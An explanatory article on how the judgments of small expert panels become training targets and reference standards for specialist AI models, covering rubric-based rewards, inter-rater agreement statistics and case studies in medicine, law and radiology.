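# Whose judgment a specialist AI model learns when a small expert panel writes its training targets

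## How a few experts' judgments become a model's training targets

Specialist AI models answer questions in fields such as medicine, law, psychotherapy and finance, where people normally turn to a trained professional. Most start as a general language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers then train the model further for the specialty, which requires some record of what a good answer looks like. A computer can often check answers in mathematics and programming, but it can't check a reply to a frightened patient or an opinion on a disputed will in the same way, so developers ask specialists to set the standard.

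A target is whatever the model has to match in training or grading: a label, a model answer, a preference between two answers, or a list of scored criteria. Anyone whose judgment goes into a target is a labeler. A project's expert panel is the group of specialists who do this work, and often between two and a dozen of them judge any one item. Developers sometimes speak of distilling the panel's judgment into a model, meaning that they train the model to behave in a way that reflects the judgment of a few people. In its more common technical sense, distilling means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Many projects combine the two by having a strong model draft material that the experts then correct.

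### From labels to principles

The simplest target is a label, a choice from a fixed list. For example, a dermatologist might mark a photograph as benign or malignant, or a psychiatrist might mark a chatbot's reply as desirable or undesirable. Training adjusts the model to give the recorded label a higher probability. When several experts label the same item, developers need a rule to combine their judgments into one target, a step known as aggregation. Majority vote is a common rule, but it discards any disagreement, so a two-to-one split produces the same target as a unanimous vote.

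A written answer carries much more. In supervised fine-tuning, an expert writes the reply that the model should have given, and training raises the probability of each successive word of it. For a question x and an expert answer made up of words y₁ to y_T, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_t−1).

Every word counts in that sum, so the model learns the expert's tone, ordering and habits of reassurance along with the facts, and nothing in the training marks which of these the expert thought essential. This kind of imitation may also generalize poorly to new questions. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model on 3,000 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. Its score on those questions rose from 41.3 to about 52 percent, but its score on 2,000 held-out questions showed no lasting gain. The result suggests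 a risk without establishing its size, because the experiment used one small model and answers that GPT-5.1 had written to fit the physicians' criteria.

Comparisons ask less of the expert, who reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a numerical score r. The usual formula ties the scores to the choices:

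probability that an expert prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the expert should choose each half the time, and if A scores 2 points higher, the expert should choose A about 88 percent of the time. During reinforcement learning, the specialist model writes new answers, the reward model scores them without any expert reading them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The experts' choices also don't record their reasons, so a physician who preferred an answer for its correct dose and one who preferred it for its kindness produce the same data.

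A rubric puts the reasons for a judgment in writing, as a list of weighted criteria that a person or a grading model uses to score an answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) survey the move from single scores to rubrics in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. They say a good rubric should state its criteria in words, organize them, keep them independent of one another, and let different graders check them with the same result. The score is normally the points an answer earns divided by the positive points available. Developers first used rubrics mainly to test models, and now also use the score directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. Outsiders can read a rubric and object to it more easily than they can a reward model, but someone still has to decide which criteria to include and how many points each is worth.

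The most general targets are principles that cover many cases. Lyu and colleagues noticed that physicians who corrected rubrics kept making the same kinds of change, so they clustered the corrected rubrics and worked with physicians to reduce them to 119 principles. Under one principle, the model should state its limits and avoid a definite diagnosis when only an examination or a test could settle a serious question. For a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies the urgency, the uncertainty, the expertise of the person asking and the type of task, then turns the matching principles into a rubric. The team produced rubrics for 16,872 more questions this way, without a physician writing any of them.

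### One criterion and eight sampled answers

A rubric steers training through the points it assigns. *HealthBench*, a guide to the test of that name in Inspect Evals, a public library of AI evaluations, explains the scoring with a sample case. A 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes writes that her doctor wants to start her on insulin. She is scared of needles, worries about low blood sugar, and asks what she should know. The rubric offers 22 points: 7 for instructions on safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear of needles, 5 for explaining why patients need insulin, and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. Two more criteria subtract points for invented facts and needlessly technical language.

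Suppose a developer uses this rubric as a reward. The model writes eight answers to the woman's question, which differ because the model picks each word partly at random. A grading model marks each criterion "met" or "not met" for every answer. All eight answers avoid the penalties and earn 17 of the 22 points, but only three earn the remaining 5 points for explaining why patients need insulin. Those three score 22/22, or 1, and the other five score 17/22, or 0.77.

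A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then compares each answer with its siblings. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, give the rule:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the group's standard deviation.

Here the mean is 0.86 and the standard deviation is 0.11, so the three answers with the explanation get an advantage of +1.29 and the five without it get −0.77. Training raises the probability of every word in those three answers and lowers it for every word in the other five. Developers cap the size of each step and penalize drift from the starting model, so one update changes little, but training pushes the model in the same direction whenever a similar criterion appears.

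A second, equally competent physician might leave that criterion out because the patient's own doctor has already recommended insulin and the patient is worried about needles and low blood sugar. On this physician's rubric, all eight answers would earn 17 points out of 17, so the standard deviation would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group. The entire update under the first rubric therefore comes from that one criterion, and it favors three answers over five that the second physician would have scored just as highly. If the three favored answers are also longer or more like a textbook, training favors those traits too, because every word in an answer gets the same advantage.

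When answers differ only in whether they include the explanation, the advantages are the same whether the author gave it 1 point or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. Weights matter when answers differ on several criteria. For example, an answer that explains the need for insulin but ignores the needles earns 16 points, while one that addresses the needles but doesn't explain the need for insulin earns 17.

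Training reinforces rarer behavior even more strongly. If only one answer in the eight had included the explanation, its advantage would have been 2.65, twice that of each of the three. Often no answer in the group meets an unusual demand, and the model then learns nothing about that demand from the group. Bansal and colleagues calculate that when a model succeeds one time in ten, 43 percent of groups of eight contain no contrast to learn from.

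In their experiment at the investment firm Vanguard, Bansal and colleagues used about 100 expert-graded examples to help score over 600,000 training attempts. Specialists graded rewritten search queries and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria. A grading model applied the rubric while the query-rewriting model trained on some 79,000 questions, with eight attempts at each. The rubric supplied between 15 and 45 percent of the reward. The rest came from an automatic measure of whether the search had found the answer, which limited the influence of an expert's quirks. Medical and legal projects seldom have such a second signal. Before training began, the team checked the rubric against the specialists' own grades. Such a check can show that a rubric misstates the specialists' views, but not that other experts would disagree with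 them. Bansal and colleagues warn that a small group's blind spots can spread into the trained model.

### How many experts judged each item

Developers tend to report the size of the whole panel. Usually far fewer people judged any given item, and that number is sometimes unknown outside the project.

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, is the clearest case of learning from written answers, partly because its first two versions faithfully copied their training examples and still failed. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that the team first used conversations from peer-support websites, and the model gave a depressed user despairing replies. The team then tried transcripts of recorded therapy sessions. Nicholas Jacobson, the project's senior researcher, says in Pushkin's *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025) that this version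 replied "mm hmm" and soon traced most problems to the user's parents. Clinicians were happy with about one reply in ten.

So the team wrote its own examples, which took about 100 people more than 100,000 hours in total. Jacobson describes the writers as postdoctoral researchers, graduate students and undergraduates, though accounts of Therabot tend to stress its senior clinicians. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, for example, mentions a board-certified psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist on the team that developed the dialogues. The writers worked through treatment manuals chapter by chapter, picked the techniques that would suit a text chat (most of cognitive behavioral therapy did), and wrote both the patient's lines and the therapist's. Another member of the team reviewed each dialogue before it was used for training, so it seems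 that two people, both from the same laboratory, usually worked on each one.

With this material, the share of satisfactory replies rose to about 90 percent, as judged by the team that had written the targets. The researchers also tested Therabot on patients, which most such projects have not done. Psychiatric News reports that depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 27, fell by 6.13 points among users in four weeks and by 2.63 points among people on a waiting list. This is good evidence that the dialogues were useful, but a comparison with no treatment can't show whether a different laboratory's dialogues would have done as well or better. It is also unclear how much of the model's behavior came from the dialogues, because accounts of its training differ. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of the field, describes Therabot as two existing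 language models with further training, whereas Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, told Valley News (2026) that the team trained its own model from scratch.

OpenAI drew on a larger and more senior group when it changed how ChatGPT handles psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) credits more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. Each did at least one of four jobs: writing ideal replies, analyzing the model's replies, rating their safety, or giving general advice. The total therefore includes both people who wrote targets and people who may only have given general advice. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed just over 1,800 replies. OpenAI reports how often the raters agreed, so some replies must have had at least two raters, but it does not publish the number of raters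 per reply.

The clinicians' judgments also passed through OpenAI's own staff before reaching the model. The company wrote detailed guides to desired and undesired behavior, asked outside experts to review its definitions and policies, and used the guides to teach the model and track its progress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that grading models then scored replies against company policy. On the new mental health test, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27 to 93 percent in under two months. This shows that training can quickly move a model much closer to a written standard, but the figures don't show how much of that standard came from the clinicians.

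HealthBench has the best-known panel size, 262 physicians in 60 countries. According to Inspect Evals, the test contains 5,000 conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, or about ten criteria per conversation. If a single physician had written each rubric, the average panel member would have set the standard alone for about nineteen conversations. More is known about a subset called HealthBench Consensus, which OpenAI labels "Validated by 2+ physicians." Inspect Evals describes it as 3,671 conversations scored on 34 important behaviors about which physicians strongly agreed. The label does not cover criteria specific to a single conversation, where an author's personal taste can have the most influence.

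A test like this shapes models even when nobody trains on it directly, because developers keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that its physicians have reviewed over 700,000 model responses and that their feedback becomes rubrics for measuring progress. That averages about 2,700 responses for each of the roughly 260 physicians.

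HealthBench Professional, the newer test, uses questions that clinicians ask. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes 525 cases, each with its own physician-developed rubric. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's, mentions several levels of physician scoring, which suggests that more than one doctor contributed to the scoring of a case. Part of the standard comes from the test's designers rather than from physicians. *MDIA* (2026), a report on TietAI's medical system, notes that the scoring deducts a little for every character beyond 2,000, so an answer of 4,400 characters loses about 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect. TietAI cut its average answer length by more than a third, and its score rose by about 0.01. The grading model also affects the score. On identical criteria, the same system scored 0.63 with one grader and 0.66 with another.

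Lyu and colleagues are unusually open about who did what in ClinAlign. They sifted 103,575 public chatbot queries for medical ones and kept 7,034, each with a pair of answers. Three physicians independently chose the better answer in each pair, and the majority choice became the target. They were unanimous on only 55 percent of pairs. The rest split two to one, so the target would have reversed if one physician in the majority had chosen differently. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the winning choice. One physician proposed corrections and a second audited them, and they repeated this until both accepted the rubric. This is a form of adjudication, which means settling disagreements by discussion or by a further expert's ruling.

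Up to five of the 111 physicians could therefore have worked on a single item. In total, they spent 632 hours. If that includes the voting, they averaged less than five and a half minutes per item across all five steps. Three quarters of the rubrics needed only one round of correction. Some drafts were no doubt good, but at that pace a physician is more likely to remove a wrong criterion than to think of a missing one, so a fair amount of the clinical judgment the trained model learns may have come from GPT-5.1.

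Lawyers had more time in *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of open-ended questions about Chinese law that is not used for training. Each expert earned between $44 and $74 per question. All were practitioners or doctoral students who had passed the national qualifying examination. They first agreed on common standards for eight recurring situations, such as missing facts or an urgent deadline. Three experts then worked on each question in separate rounds, first writing a reference answer and then criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. The team merged their drafts into one rubric per question, with about 19 criteria on average.

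Comparing three independent drafts is a good way to find out which criteria all lawyers would write and which only one would, but merging them removes that information unless somebody keeps the drafts. The team then ran a large, a medium and a small version of the same language model on every question and flagged questions where the scores did not follow the order of size or barely differed. An AI-assisted process proposed repairs, which legal experts had to approve, and the team dropped questions that still failed to separate the models. Of 872 annotated questions, 649 remained. A rubric that ranks models in the expected order is useful to a test designer, but it could still contain demands that a second group of lawyers would find odd.

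Some published scores compare physicians' answers with criteria that other physicians wrote. Physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13, according to Inspect Evals, and physician-written answers to HealthBench Professional scored 0.44. These scores may understate how far doctors agree with the criteria. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports OpenAI's caution that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies. A busy physician may also leave out a point that they would readily accept as a criterion. A fair test would give the same questions to a second panel, chosen in the same way and kept apart from the first, and check whether it wrote the same targets.

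## What agreement between experts measures

Developers who check their experts tend to report inter-rater agreement, which is how closely the members of one panel matched each other, because a second panel costs money. Many report no figure at all, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of major papers on training from human feedback, most of which gave no agreement figure in their methods sections. Published figures use several measures, and the same ratings can score well on one and poorly on another.

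### Percent agreement and kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same answer. With three or more raters, it is the share of rater pairs that match, averaged over the items. Some matches happen by chance. If two physicians each choose 90 of 100 replies at random to pass, they will still agree on about 82 of the 100.

Jacob Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, subtracts this luck:

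κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Each possible answer contributes the product of the two raters' rates of giving it, and P_e is the sum of these products. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means as much agreement as chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

HealthBench provides a good example. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgments in which physicians marked whether an AI reply met a given criterion. The physicians marked it as met 77.0 percent of the time, and they disagreed with each other on 22.5 percent of cases. If every physician passes replies at the same rate, then

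P_e = 0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65

κ = (0.775 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36.

The kappa is approximate and slightly too low. About 94 percent of cases had exactly two graders, but the rest had up to five, and the 22.5 percent disagreement rate counts any split among them.

Based on the same totals, a kappa of 0.36 means that two physicians judging 100 cases would both pass about 66, both fail about 12 and split on about 22. So when one physician marks a criterion as unmet, a second agrees only about half the time. Physicians strongly agreed that these 34 consensus criteria were important, so experts can agree on a standard and still disagree about whether a particular answer meets it.

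Fleiss' kappa extends the formula to three or more raters and allows different people to judge different items. P_o becomes the share of rater pairs that match, and P_e is calculated from everyone's pooled answers, as in the HealthBench calculation. ClinAlign's three physicians were unanimous on 55 percent of their choices between two answers. All three pairs of physicians match when the vote is unanimous, and one of the three matches when it splits two to one, so P_o = 0.55 + 0.45 × 1/3 = 0.70. If the physicians picked the first and second answers equally often, P_e is 0.5 and kappa is 0.40.

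Most of the words people use to describe kappa values come from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. They called values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They also called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing a single example. In that example, a neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans read the same patients' records and sorted them into four levels of certainty about multiple sclerosis. The two neurologists chose the same level for 43 percent of the Winnipeg patients and 48 percent of the New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.21 and 0.30, both in the fair range.

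Researchers have used the scale widely ever since. *Interobserver variability studies in diagnostic imaging*, a systematic review, found that most of the studies it covered used the scale to interpret kappa. McHugh, in a 2012 guide for health researchers, credits the scale to Cohen but considers it too lenient, and argues that readers should have little confidence in results with a kappa below 0.60. HealthBench's physicians would fall well below that threshold. But no single cut-off suits every purpose, because what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the ratings, as the course notes *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* point out.

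### When one answer dominates

Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Suppose two physicians each review 100 replies, fail the same number of them, and disagree on 10.

| Replies each physician fails | Replies both fail | Percent agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 20 | 15 | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0 | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |

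Kappa falls from 0.80 to below zero as bad replies become rarer, even though the number of disagreements stays the same. Two equally careful physicians could get a kappa of 0.80 on one set of replies and 0.44 on another, so a low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that they hold very different views. McHugh describes a real case from laboratory medicine in which human and automated readings of samples agreed 94.2 percent of the time, but kappa was only 0.555. For this reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappas from different studies can't be compared reliably.

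Still, the low kappa in the last row of the table is a useful warning. Those physicians agree on 90 replies because most replies were fine, but they never fail the same one. The 90 percent agreement is badly misleading for a developer who wants experts to catch rare, dangerous replies. Publishing all four counts (both pass, both fail, and the two kinds of split) would show readers how often the experts agree on passes and on failures.

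OpenAI has not published how many of ChatGPT's mental health replies its clinicians judged desirable or undesirable. It reports that they agreed 71 to 77 percent of the time, which it calls "fair", so a second clinician would have given the opposite verdict on roughly one reply in four. If the clinicians judged half of the replies desirable, those percentages give kappas of 0.42 to 0.54. If they judged 77 percent desirable, the pass rate on HealthBench, the kappas drop to between 0.18 and 0.35. The company chose difficult conversations, so the true share may be nearer half.

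### Ratings on a scale

In its basic form, kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as just as serious a disagreement as a 1 against a 5. For scores on a scale, researchers more often use Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines alpha as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average disagreement between ratings from the whole set, regardless of item. One common version, described in the software guide *krippendorffsalpha*, measures disagreement as the squared difference between two scores, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Alpha can be calculated with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. Based on his work on coding texts, Krippendorff considers data with an alpha below 0.67 too unreliable to support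 conclusions and requires at least 0.80 for firm ones.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + remaining variance).

Rater variance comes from some raters scoring more generously than others, and the remaining variance covers everything else. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, list ten forms of the ICC. The formula above measures absolute agreement, so it gives a lower ICC when one rater always scores a point below a colleague, a constant gap that a consistency ICC ignores. Some forms measure the reliability of a single rater's scores and others that of the average of several raters' scores, which is always higher if the raters agree at all.

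Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists score 360 AI replies on eight five-point scales. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) across all the scales was 0.269, so about 27 percent of the variation in scores came from differences between replies. Jafari and colleagues use Domenic Cicchetti's cutoffs, which rate an ICC below 0.40 as poor and one of 0.75 or more as excellent. Koo and Li put the cutoffs for poor and excellent at 0.5 and 0.9, though they say that no standard values exist. An ICC of 0.45 is therefore fair by Cicchetti's cutoffs but poor by Koo and Li's.

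As with kappa, the choice of items can lower the ICC. Suppose the rater variance and the remaining variance add up to 0.5. If the replies range from dangerous to excellent, with an item variance of 1.5, the ICC is 0.75. If the same raters see only replies from good models, with an item variance of 0.25, the ICC drops to 0.33, even though the raters are just as careful. The problem should grow as models improve and their answers become harder to tell apart. Koo and Li recommend at least 30 varied items and three raters.

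The psychiatrists' measured agreement was lowest on how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits (ICC 0.087, alpha −0.203). One psychiatrist gave 92 percent of the replies a 2, while another spread scores across 3, 4 and 5. When one rater's scores barely vary, there is little variation for the other raters' scores to match.

Alpha can be negative because raters differ in strictness. If one rater always gives 4 and another always gives 2, their ratings of the same reply always differ by two points, but two ratings drawn from the whole set often come from the same rater and match exactly. D_o is then about twice D_e, and alpha is close to −1, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another. Jafari and colleagues interpret their negative alpha as a sign that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. However, the ICC for the same scores is small and positive, so it seems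 more likely that the psychiatrists differed greatly in strictness and agreed slightly about which replies were better.

### How many raters a stable average needs

Averaging several experts' scores cancels part of each one's error. With k raters, the error variance in the average shrinks to 1/k of its original size. If r is the single-rater ICC, this leads to the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910:

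reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

For the three psychiatrists, this gives 3 × 0.269 / (1 + 2 × 0.269) = 0.525, the figure that Jafari and colleagues report for their averaged scores. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a chosen reliability R:

k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R)).

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take about 11 psychiatrists per reply, and 42 for the scale on the AI's limits. ClinAlign used three physicians per choice, and HealthBench usually used two.

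The formula assumes that the extra raters come from the same population as the first ones. Jafari and colleagues chose their psychiatrists to differ in specialty and outlook, not at random from the profession. Eight more psychiatrists might agree with each other more or less than these three did. Koo and Li explain that researchers can extend an ICC to other raters only if they sampled the original ones from that wider group; otherwise, the ICC describes only the original raters. The calculation is the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from the number alone whether it applies to other raters.

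The formula also assumes that raters' errors are independent. Suppose every rater trained at the same clinic and learned to mark down any reply that mentions medication. This shared bias makes their scores rise and fall together, so the ICC counts it as a real difference between replies. Adding more raters from the clinic won't average the bias out, but it will raise the reported reliability.

Even a very reliable average may be a poor training target. Suppose half of all experts would give a reply 5 because it sends the user straight to a crisis line, and the other half would give it 1 because they expect the user to close the chat. A large panel's average will consistently be about 3, a score none of its members would give. Adding raters would make that average easier to reproduce without making it a better target.

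### How disagreement limits measured accuracy

When experts disagree while setting a reference standard (the answers scored as correct), their disagreement also limits how well anyone else can score against it. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*. If 60 percent of experts choose the majority answer to each question, another expert who answers as they do will match it 60 percent of the time. That expert has about a 16 in a million chance of matching it on at least 80 of 100 such questions. If 90 percent of experts choose the majority answer, the chance is 99 percent.

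Elangovan and colleagues analyzed 500 chest X-rays, each labeled by five radiologists, with the majority label as the reference standard. Three other radiologists, scored against that standard, averaged 95 percent accuracy on findings where the five were unanimous and 63 percent where the five had split three to two.

Disagreement among experts can make a weak model look like an expert. To compare models with radiologists, Elangovan and colleagues used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops with both missed findings and false alarms. On enlarged hearts, Google's Gemini 3 scored only 0.02 below the radiologists overall, but 0.35 below them on the X-rays where all five radiologists agreed. The X-rays they disagreed on had lowered their overall score and hidden most of the gap. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of expert agreement, especially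 when overall performance is below 80 percent.

The limit also affects models that grade other models. On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 scored an average F1 of 0.709 across "met" and "not met" against physicians' verdicts. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that the score mainly reflects disagreement among the physicians. The HealthBench totals support them, since one physician scored the same way against another would get about 0.68.

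A model can nevertheless score higher than the experts without having more knowledge than they do. The 60 percent calculation assumes that a panel's majority agrees with the majority of all experts, but a small panel's majority can differ. Suppose 60 percent of all qualified experts would pass a certain kind of reply, and five of them, picked at random for each reply, set the target by majority vote. The target will be "pass" only 68 percent of the time. A sixth expert, who is also 60 percent likely to say "pass", matches the target 54 percent of the time, while a model that always outputs "pass" matches it 68 percent of the time. No model can do better over many such replies unless it has some information about the five people who voted. If the same five set every target, a model could learn their habits and score above 68 percent, and its higher score would then measure how well it imitates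 them.

### Neither correct nor representative

High agreement doesn't show that experts are right, because raters who agree can all be wrong. Five radiologists might all miss a small fracture that a later scan reveals, and their agreement on that image would still be 100 percent. If a sixth had spotted it, agreement would have been lower, even though the panel would have included a correct reading. McHugh treats 80 percent agreement as meaning that 20 percent of the data are wrong, because only one of two raters who disagree can be correct, but this leaves out errors that both raters make. McHugh's article also quotes Cohen's observation that there is usually "no criterion for the 'correctness' of judgments", which is why researchers use agreement instead.

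High agreement also does not show that a panel represents its profession, because the calculation includes only the people who took part. Two therapists may give nearly identical scores because the same supervisor trained them both. A kappa of 0.9 between them does not show how a therapist from another tradition would score the same replies. If a developer replaces a panel's one dissenter with someone who trained alongside the others, agreement will probably rise, but the model will learn from a panel that represents less of the profession.

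## When there is a fact for experts to be right about: medicine and law

AI developers usually call a reference standard (the answers scored as correct) "ground truth". Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023), in *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, explain that the phrase normally means information known to be true from objective evidence, but in AI it means the data used to teach an algorithm. An expert's label can therefore be ground truth in the AI sense without being known to be true.

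Experts' answers to some questions can be checked against a later outcome. Kucharski, in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, gives the example of a livestock competition that Francis Galton described in 1907. Hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox, and their guesses averaged 1,197 pounds. The ox weighed 1,198 pounds on the scale.

Other questions can be settled only by convention. Kucharski describes a project in which people tagged 58,000 Reddit comments with emotions. One comment read "Good because I've been waiting since September!", and five people gave five different answers. The project kept any emotion that at least two people had chosen, so the official answer became "approval", which three of the five had not picked. The commenter presumably felt some emotion, but nobody asked them what it was. A model trained on the official answers later matched them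 better than 87 percent of the taggers did. Kucharski argues that the model had, at best, learned the project's rule for combining answers.

Sometimes an answer is correct because an authority decided on it. LIBOR, once a leading benchmark interest rate, was an average of estimates submitted by banks. The official rate on a given day was whatever that procedure produced, even if every bank had misjudged the market. Similarly, someone who loses a final appeal in court has lost the case, whatever other lawyers think of the reasoning.

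Low agreement doesn't show which kind of standard a question has. Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, place questions on a spectrum from subjective to objective and expect agreement to rise toward the objective end. They also list medical tasks with very low kappas, such as 0.25 for grading slides of ovarian cancer. But people can disagree widely about the weight of an ox, which has a definite answer, and agree closely about a convention they all learned from the same textbook.

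### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Patient outcomes can reveal what an expert standard misses, as in osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. Researchers developed the scale in white British populations and published it in 1957. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more knee pain than white patients with the same grade. Stress or other causes outside the knee might explain the difference, as most earlier research suggested, but the scale might also miss damage that causes pain.

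A team of computer scientists, economists and a health researcher tested the second possibility by changing the target. They used X-rays from 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, and who had rated the pain in each knee on a 100-point questionnaire. The team trained a neural network on 25,049 X-ray observations to predict the patient's own pain score, and tested it on 11,320 observations from 1,295 other patients. The radiologists still had some influence, because the team also trained the network to predict their grades as a secondary task, to steer it toward medically meaningful features.

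On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The team then estimated the gap between patients whose knees looked equally bad. When they measured severity by the radiologists' grades, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades accounted for only 9 percent of it. When they used the network's prediction, the gap was 6.1 points, 43 percent smaller than the original. The network also accounted for 32 percent of the pain gap between income groups, compared with 16 percent for the grades, and 30 percent of the gap between education groups, compared with 8 percent.

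According to National Academies slides on the study, if an image of the knee predicts the pain, the pain is in the knee. That follows only if the network used signs of damage. Neural networks often find shortcuts, patterns that happen to correlate with the answer. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes an experiment on X-rays from the same collection, in which models predicted whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Knees contain no such information, so the models must have picked up something else, perhaps traces of where each patient lived or which machine took the X-ray.

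The pain team had checked for several shortcuts. Their network still predicted pain among patients of the same race and income group, and they found no sign that it relied on a single recruitment site. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose predicted pain was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. A pure shortcut seems unlikely, but the team could not say which features of the knee the network used, and they had no X-rays from outside the collection to test it on.

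They also retrained the network without any Black patients. This version accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the radiologists' grades did, while networks trained on equally large mixed groups averaged 4.9 times as much. So changing the target helped even when the patients were less diverse, and greater diversity roughly doubled the benefit.

The radiologists could have read every X-ray correctly and agreed on every grade, and the grades would still have left out whatever the network found. An expert's label here is a good measure of a knee's grade on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, but a poor measure of how much damage in the knee is likely to hurt. A developer who trained a model on the grades would have had no way of noticing this, because the model's test scores would have been based on the same scale.

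Pain is also an imperfect standard because it depends on much besides the knee. The network explained only 16 percent of the variation in pain between patients, against 10 percent for the radiologists' grades. The choice of standard could still affect treatment. In a simulation, the team counted a knee as a candidate for surgery if the patient was in severe pain and the damage looked severe. Replacing the radiologists' grades with the network's predictions raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11 to 22 percent. Nobody yet knows whether surgery would help those additional patients.

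Developers often train on expert readings, even though outcomes are so informative, partly because the readings are easier to get. According to the National Academies slides, every hospital stores X-rays with the radiologist's interpretation, while X-rays paired with patients' accounts of their pain are much harder to find.

### Good scores and disappointing tools

Buyers of medical AI can run into the same problem when a tool with excellent published scores does badly in their own hospital. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital while its managers, most of them practicing radiologists, considered five AI tools. The researchers sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews. All five tools had high published scores but disappointed the managers in trials at the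 hospital.

| Tool | Source of the developers' reference standard | Published score | Reference standard in the hospital's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining brain tumors | One of four experts, corrected by a neuroradiologist | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Estimating bone age | Average of three pediatric radiologists | 0.99 | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Sorting urgent chest X-rays | Four radiologists | 0.85 to 0.97 | Two chest radiologists in consensus |
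| Reading mammograms | Biopsy results | 0.93 | One breast radiologist |
| Reading breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a physician's diagnosis a year later | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist, with biopsies where available |

Most of these scores are AUCs, which measure how often a tool ranks a diseased case above a healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The brain tumor scores measure how much the tool's outline overlaps with the expert's.

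Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment by distinguishing know-what from know-how. Labels record an expert's conclusion but not how the expert reached it. A breast radiologist normally compares a new mammogram with the patient's earlier ones, and failing to do so would count as malpractice. In the mammogram study, the radiologists saw no earlier images because the developers wanted a fair comparison with a model that had none. One manager said this was "not even close to real practice". The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and none of the patient's clinical history.

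The table suggests another explanation for some of the poor results. The hospital's trials compared each tool with one or two local experts, who may have followed different conventions from the developers' experts. For instance, radiologists estimate bone age by matching a child's hand X-ray to pictures in an atlas, and hospitals use different atlases. One manager wondered whether the algorithm had "been taught" differently. The chest radiologists changed a label for their own trial and counted an enlarged heart as normal. A tool could do badly in such a trial because it was poor or because it had learned another hospital's conventions, and comparing it with one or two local readers can't show which.

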